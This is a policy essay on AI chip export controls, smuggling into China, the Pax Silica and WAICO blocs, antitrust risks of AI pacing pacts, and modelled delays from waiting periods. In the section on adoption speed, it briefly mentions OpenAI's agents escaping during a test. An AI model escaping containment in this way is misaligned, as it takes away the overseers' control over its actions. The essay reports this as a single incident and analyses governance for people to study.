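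This is a low limit for training. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips would need almost 13 months for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Connected data centres count as one, so a company can't get around the limit by splitting a training run between them. It could use more chips in total to answer users' questions, by renting up to the limit at each of several sites that don't share work.

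The rule applies to almost everyone who handles the chips. Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are, and if the operator won't tell them, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Operators that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips already installed if the operator later rents them to a restricted customer. Chip factories need a licence to deliver some advanced chips to designers that BIS hasn't approved or authorised.

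BIS also added a licence requirement for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says they must report monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and blacklisting under the rule, so it relies more on pressure than agreement.

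The United States has sometimes loosened its export policy. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it possible to sell H200 chips to China. The rule limits shipments of a product to half of what American customers receive, and forbids suppliers to divert factory capacity from those customers. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

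### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The clearest effect is on the supply of chips. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares China's leading AI chip designer, Huawei, with its American rival Nvidia. It measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
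| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The controls contribute to this by denying Huawei's manufacturing partner the best lithography machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's partner can. They also keep Huawei from getting enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and Huawei has relied on foreign stocks and smuggling. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

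These figures don't show how large the gap would be without controls, because Chinese chipmaking was already behind in 2022. They also leave out the chips China gets from abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, mostly through domestic companies and rented foreign data centres. The November rule could therefore matter a great deal, but it is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

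Smuggling has weakened the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI made one estimate from indictments and reports of missing chips, with a median of about 530,000, and another from journalists' findings about sellers in China, with a median of about 700,000. Some cases appear in both datasets, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, but public allegations alone add up to almost 300,000.

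The smuggling is also discouraging for verification. The smuggled chips made up roughly 3 percent of the world's compute, more than twice the AI Futures Project's upper estimate of what China could hide under Plan A. But Plan A would have Chinese cooperation and auditors at every chip factory, which export controls lack.

The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). DeepSeek's success is often cited as proof that the controls failed, but it is better evidence that the first controls had a gap than that strict ones don't work. Chinese laboratories have continued to train large models since then. In July 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish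 World AI Cooperation Organization* listed among its headlines Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chip controls cannot recall a model like this once a laboratory has published it, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes.

Controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Nvidia says its exclusion from China helped competitors build larger communities of customers and developers. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but the claim is plausible because Huawei's customers would otherwise have bought many Nvidia chips.

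The controls probably accelerated a programme that China would have pursued anyway, but it is harder to say how much of the investment is a response to them. China had already set targets in 2015 for making its own chips, and in 2025 it restricted imports of one Nvidia chip after Washington had allowed sales again. So far, the extra money has not made up for the missing machines and memory.

### Pax Silica

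Pax Silica is mainly meant to secure inputs for its members, whereas export controls deny them to China. Its founding declaration calls for joint investment, protection of sensitive technologies and less dependence on suppliers that could use that dependence as leverage, according to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). The Atlantic Council describes members with different strengths: Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, Israel and Britain design chips, and at least three members have committed money from state investment funds.

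Pax Silica started with eleven countries and by June 2026 had 20, plus the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). At a meeting that month, 35 countries signed a declaration on "AI opportunity". Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the group, said governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction".

On 15 November, the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica also signed the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories agree on which technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, and they plan five working groups on subjects such as supply chains, adoption and "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The Netherlands, a member whose lithography machines are among the coalition's strongest assets, did not sign. According to Radar Digital's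 *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

Pax Silica has produced more plans than results. Its Pax Pass project would speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama by approving trusted shippers in advance. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports proposals for $50 million to check cargo there and for a $250 million fund. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a leading Nvidia chip, $250 million would buy about 6,000 chips, or 0.1 percent of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. The group could still speed up development by preventing shortages or attracting private money, but there is little sign yet that it has.

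### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures at the end of the month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru has since put the total at 38. No G7 or EU country has joined, as The Business Times' *Waico* reports.

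Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. WAICO's priorities are training and research, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists common technical standards and support for open-source AI. The published descriptions of the agreement include no power for WAICO to inspect developers, limit models or punish members.

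WAICO is therefore unlikely to restrain China's AI laboratories, and it may not speed them up much either. Most members have little advanced AI to contribute. China could gain foreign customers and wider use of its standards, which would give its companies more revenue for research. But serving those customers takes chips, and the Hudson Institute reports that Chinese AI companies routinely acknowledge they don't have enough computing power.

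WAICO has barely started work. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement in November. The most concrete offer connected with WAICO's launch is Xi's promise of 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries.

### Countries that deal with both sides

The November chip rule singles out at least 11 of the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists. It also affects two members of Pax Silica.

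| What the rule does | WAICO members | Pax Silica members |
|---|---|---|
| Limits how much computing power companies based there can rent abroad without a licence | Belarus, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Russia | None |
| Adds a licence requirement for advanced chips shipped there | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia | Singapore, United Arab Emirates |

Sudan and Venezuela also belong to WAICO and were under a US arms embargo in 2025. If they still are, the WAICO total is 13. Others already needed licences. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries covered by earlier rules.

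Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration one day before BIS released the rule. Israeli chip designers can't qualify for one of the rule's two types of approval. Membership in Pax Silica evidently doesn't guarantee access to American chips, but it may still help, because Washington grants exceptions and judges licence applications case by case. The Emirates, for example, got easier access to chips earlier in 2026 after supporting the United States in the Iran war, and the November rule exempts transactions that involve only approved entities there.

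Kazakhstan is in both groups. It has minerals that Pax Silica's members want, so it can seek American and allied investment, while WAICO offers training and Chinese technology. Uzbekistan, which joined WAICO but isn't on The National's list, expects to gain foreign expertise, technology and partnerships, according to Trend's *Uzbekistan becomes co-founder of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither group has made its members choose between the two. China has invited the European Union to join WAICO, as Zerkalo.az reports, and the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

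Countries in the middle can also determine how well the export controls work. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia is a founding member of WAICO, but it wants to keep buying American chips, so it may help Washington enforce the controls.

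### Security or division

The US government argues that the controls protect its security because China's armed forces could use AI built on American chips. BIS presents the November rule as closing a loophole in earlier restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations also fears that looser rules would help Chinese laboratories catch up and let China build data centres around the world.

Beijing argues that the controls divide the world and hold poorer countries back. At the AI conference that followed WAICO's founding, Xi objected to stretching the idea of national security and to putting one country's security above others', as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. He said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not a solo by one country.

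Both governments have undermined their own arguments. If advanced chips are too dangerous for China to rent in Malaysia, it is hard to see why Nvidia should be allowed to sell it H200s directly, although direct sales bring in revenue and may keep China dependent. China restricts exports of rare earths that other countries' industries need. But Xi is right that the controls are creating two separate supply chains. Chinese developers now write more of their software for Huawei's chips, which will make the two systems harder to reunite.

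### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some people who worry about losing control of AI support the controls for a different reason. The controls could lengthen the lead that Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to catch up if the leader paused. If the controls slowed the rival's progress by a quarter, it would need 16 months, and the leader could pause four months longer.

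In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing raises the risk it is meant to avert. They argue that a country hurrying to build a lead has less time for safety research, and that a rival that fears permanent defeat may take desperate steps, which makes nuclear war more likely. They also doubt that winning would let a country dominate the losers. They favor international cooperation, possibly backed by careful deterrence.

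The reply is stronger against Pax Silica than against export controls. Pax Silica is meant to speed up its members' AI development, which brings dangerous systems closer for everyone. Export controls can widen a lead without making the leader hurry. They also leave the follower with fewer chips, which could help sustain a pause, because in Gan's model a pause can't last when the follower has as much compute as the leader. But controls increase hostility, which raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A country that expects others to keep it behind also has less reason to sign an agreement.

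Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes, as Rendall and colleagues objected, that the leader would use its lead for safety. Neither the November rule nor the San Francisco Declaration commits anyone to do so, and Helberg's remarks suggest that Pax Silica has other goals. If American companies keep developing AI at full speed, slowing China reduces the risk from Chinese systems but not from American ones.

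There is no good evidence that these blocs have slowed frontier AI development worldwide. Their export controls mostly change who gets the chips. The ban on diverting factory capacity from American customers suggests that chips are scarce enough for others to buy what China can't. Nvidia's output is still growing, and these rules don't limit the leading American laboratories. There is much better evidence that the controls have slowed China's access to compute, and they have probably also pushed China to invest more in its own chips.

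The controls could help restrain both sides if Washington offered to relax them in return for limits that inspectors could check. Beijing would gain something it wants, and Washington could restore the controls if China cheated, although it couldn't recover chips already delivered. The US Treasury would be well placed to make the offer, because the treasury secretary leads the AI talks with China and, according to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule.

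## What restraint costs innovation and market competition

If companies develop AI more slowly, patients may wait longer for new drugs and businesses for better software. If companies agree to slow down, their customers may also get less for their money, and the agreement may break competition law.

### The capability race and the market for AI products

AI companies race to build more capable models, but they also compete for customers on price and quality. Some measures restrain the race with little effect on competition for customers. In November 2026, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model in research on making future models more capable. The wording, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the model or cutting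 its price during those two weeks.

Other measures reduce market competition without slowing the AI race. If the leading developers secretly fixed a minimum subscription price, customers would pay more, but this would not delay any models. The companies might even develop them faster because they would have more money for chips.

A more capable model is usually a better product, so a pact to delay capabilities also delays products that customers would have paid for.

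### Whether competition and rules help innovation

Fernández Domingos and Han summarise older models of patent races, in which competition speeds up innovation and makes companies move early. But in 2005, Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared the patents and profit margins of British companies from the 1970s to the 1990s and found that as competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell.

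They explained the curve by how close the rivals are to each other. A company that is level with its competitors innovates to get ahead, since even a small lead lets it charge more. A company that is far behind has less reason to catch up if fierce competition will then reduce its profits. The first effect dominates when competition is weak, and the second when it is strong.

OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, so on this theory their competition drives a lot of innovation that would be lost if it ended. People who fear an arms race would see part of that loss as a benefit. But the curve is only a rough guide to AI. Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American companies in 2013 and found a mildly negative relation between competition and innovation. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in an industry where companies keep many of their best methods secret.

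Studies of regulation and standards have mixed results too. Knut Blind and colleagues (2017) compared the two using a survey of German companies. In stable markets, formal standards were associated with less efficient innovation and regulation with more efficient innovation. In uncertain markets, the associations were reversed. AI is an uncertain market, which is an argument for starting with standards, although a standard that arrives years late can't help much.

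Rules can also deter companies from growing. In France, many labour regulations apply once a company has 50 employees. Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below that size were less likely to innovate, and estimated that the rules cut French innovation by 5 to 6 percent. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the EU's privacy law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

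These results apply best to rules that cover many small companies. A limit on frontier training would affect perhaps a dozen developers, and few start-ups are close to the threshold. The studies can show what a rule costs but not whether it is worth it, because none of them measures the benefit of preventing a disaster.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model how fast society should adopt a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, some industries can't easily go back once they depend on the technology. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption.

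An invented example shows why the value of waiting depends on what society learns. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, adopting it is worth 100 now or 95 in a year. If it is dangerous, adopting it at either time causes a loss of 200. Adopting it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 on average. If a year of research would reveal any danger, waiting is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, because society would reject a dangerous technology. If the research would not reveal the danger, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 200 = 65.5.

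Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI development in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk.

Acemoglu and Lensman's result applies more directly to the use of AI than to its development. Slower adoption by hospitals and banks would not prevent an accident inside a laboratory, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents during a test. Their economic model also does not include a rival country that gains from going faster.

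### When rivals agree to delay a product

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output. A pact whose only purpose is to restrict output is illegal in itself, and the companies can't defend it by showing that it made people safer. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

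Holland & Knight expects courts to be much more sympathetic to companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables than to companies that promise each other to slow down.

The US Supreme Court has rejected safety as a defence for limiting competition before. In 1978, it ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was the problem.

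European law carries similar risks. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion. The carmakers had worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to cut them further than the law required. AI developers could face the same risk if they agreed on a minimum safety standard and promised not to exceed it.

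Lawyers disagree about whether a pact among developers to pace AI development would be legal. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He thinks the pact would be protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers hurt their case by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have presented the project as writing common safety protocols, with slower releases only a side effect.

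On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that the companies formed an illegal agreement when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day he published it. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The case looks hard to win, because praising a rival's essay is not the same as agreeing to delay a product. But even a weak lawsuit could make companies more cautious about cooperating, since American courts can award three times the actual damages.

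### What companies may lawfully do together

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares AI safety cooperation to the sharing of cybersecurity information, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed in a 2014 policy statement. The agencies wrote that companies were unlikely to face antitrust trouble for sharing technical information about threats, as long as they did not share prices, costs or business plans. The same reasoning should cover many warnings about AI, but not a joint decision on when to release a model.

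| What competing AI developers do together | Likely legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Share incident reports, model vulnerabilities and ways to stop attacks | Low |
| Fund safety research but set their own timetables | Fairly low |
| Write common tests in an open standards body | Depends on whether the tests shut out rivals |
| Tell each other their release dates or training budgets | High |
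| Agree to delay models or limit training compute | Highest |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law, gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work, and a body that notifies the government in advance can be held liable only for actual damages. The companies on the committee don't get that protection. A committee that sets a safety threshold can also affect when a competitor's model reaches the market, as AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* warns. To reduce the risk, a body can admit smaller developers, publish its reasons and let each company decide whether and when to release a model.

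Companies have had little official advice on how far they can legally cooperate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still working on the replacement. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory that has a concern. Companies can also ask the division for a business review letter, which states whether it would challenge a planned project but doesn't stop private lawsuits.

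An antitrust exemption passed by Congress would give companies more certainty. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data or models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a place for a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill in late November, and it is unclear whether the final text will include the exemption.

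Even if it passes, the Banks–Schiff exemption would not cover a coordinated slowdown. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would cover a slowdown. OpenAI says it needs no waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is consistent with the legal advice if those talks avoid release dates and the pace of development.

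Officials of both parties are wary of antitrust exemptions. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that big companies want to keep challengers out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing laws were sufficient. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts on a panel also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One said industries had long used safety as cover for standards that restricted competition.

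### The 2026 pacing debate

The debate about a slowdown began in July 2026, when staff of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which eventually had 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" this process. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

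In September, Amodei went further and proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries coordinate their standards and their pace, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes China. Placing evaluators inside companies needs no agreement between competitors, so it raises few antitrust problems. He acknowledged that parts of the coordination between developers were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

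In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) relies more on legislation. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and rules to pace frontier AI development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. He still opposes a pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

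A law could avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with each other. But it is more exposed to the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI in September of being a duopoly that wanted a pretext for a cartel. Axios reported in December that he had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Critics of big business have made similar accusations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse".

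The accusation is plausible in general. Large companies can spread legal and testing costs over far more revenue than a start-up can, and Han and colleagues cite this as a reason heavy regulation can leave a few big companies in control of a market. A slowdown would also suit a leading company that wanted to protect its position while spending less on research.

The rules in the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would apply only to developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those thresholds would exempt nearly all start-ups, which makes it hard to argue that the bill is meant to keep them out of the market.

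Other parts of the bill would protect large developers from stricter rules. Only the Commerce Department could block a model, and only if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge. The bill would override some state laws as well. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill.

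So the bill offers some evidence that a company is shaping rules to suit itself, but less evidence that it wants to block new competitors. Self-interest also doesn't prove that the danger is invented, since a company can believe in a risk and still prefer the version of a rule that costs it least. Legislators could address both problems by keeping the exemption for small developers and making it easier to block a dangerous model.

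### Why one company's delay does so little

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks to work on security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and improve their algorithms during the delay. The new model starts late but benefits from six more weeks of discoveries. The delay would probably achieve little even if every other company copied it.

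Competition would shorten the delay gained from even a complete stop by one company. Suppose four companies are equally likely to be the first to reach a dangerous capability, and one of them stops all its work for 42 days. If the companies learn nothing from each other, the stop delays the danger only when that company would have been first, which is one time in four. The average delay is therefore at most 42/4 = 10.5 days. In practice, a stop by the leader might also slow the companies that copy it, but it would give them a chance to overtake.

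A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. Lifland used the project's modelling to estimate the delay to earlier milestones.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
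|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late and research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |

The estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they are not independent, and Lifland calls his own highly uncertain. They also assume that developers apply the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The results are modest because researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse. Even 126 days is far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

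One company's restraint might matter more as an example. Amodei says other companies become more interested in a responsible practice when new recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. He calls this a "race to the top". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators in September, Altman said OpenAI would accept them too, although evaluators burden a company much less than a long delay would. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety.

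An American law could slow every American developer, but not a Chinese one. In Gan's model, even a slowdown that preserves the leader's advantage reduces the time the follower later needs to catch up. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires a deal with China. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research and development first, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.
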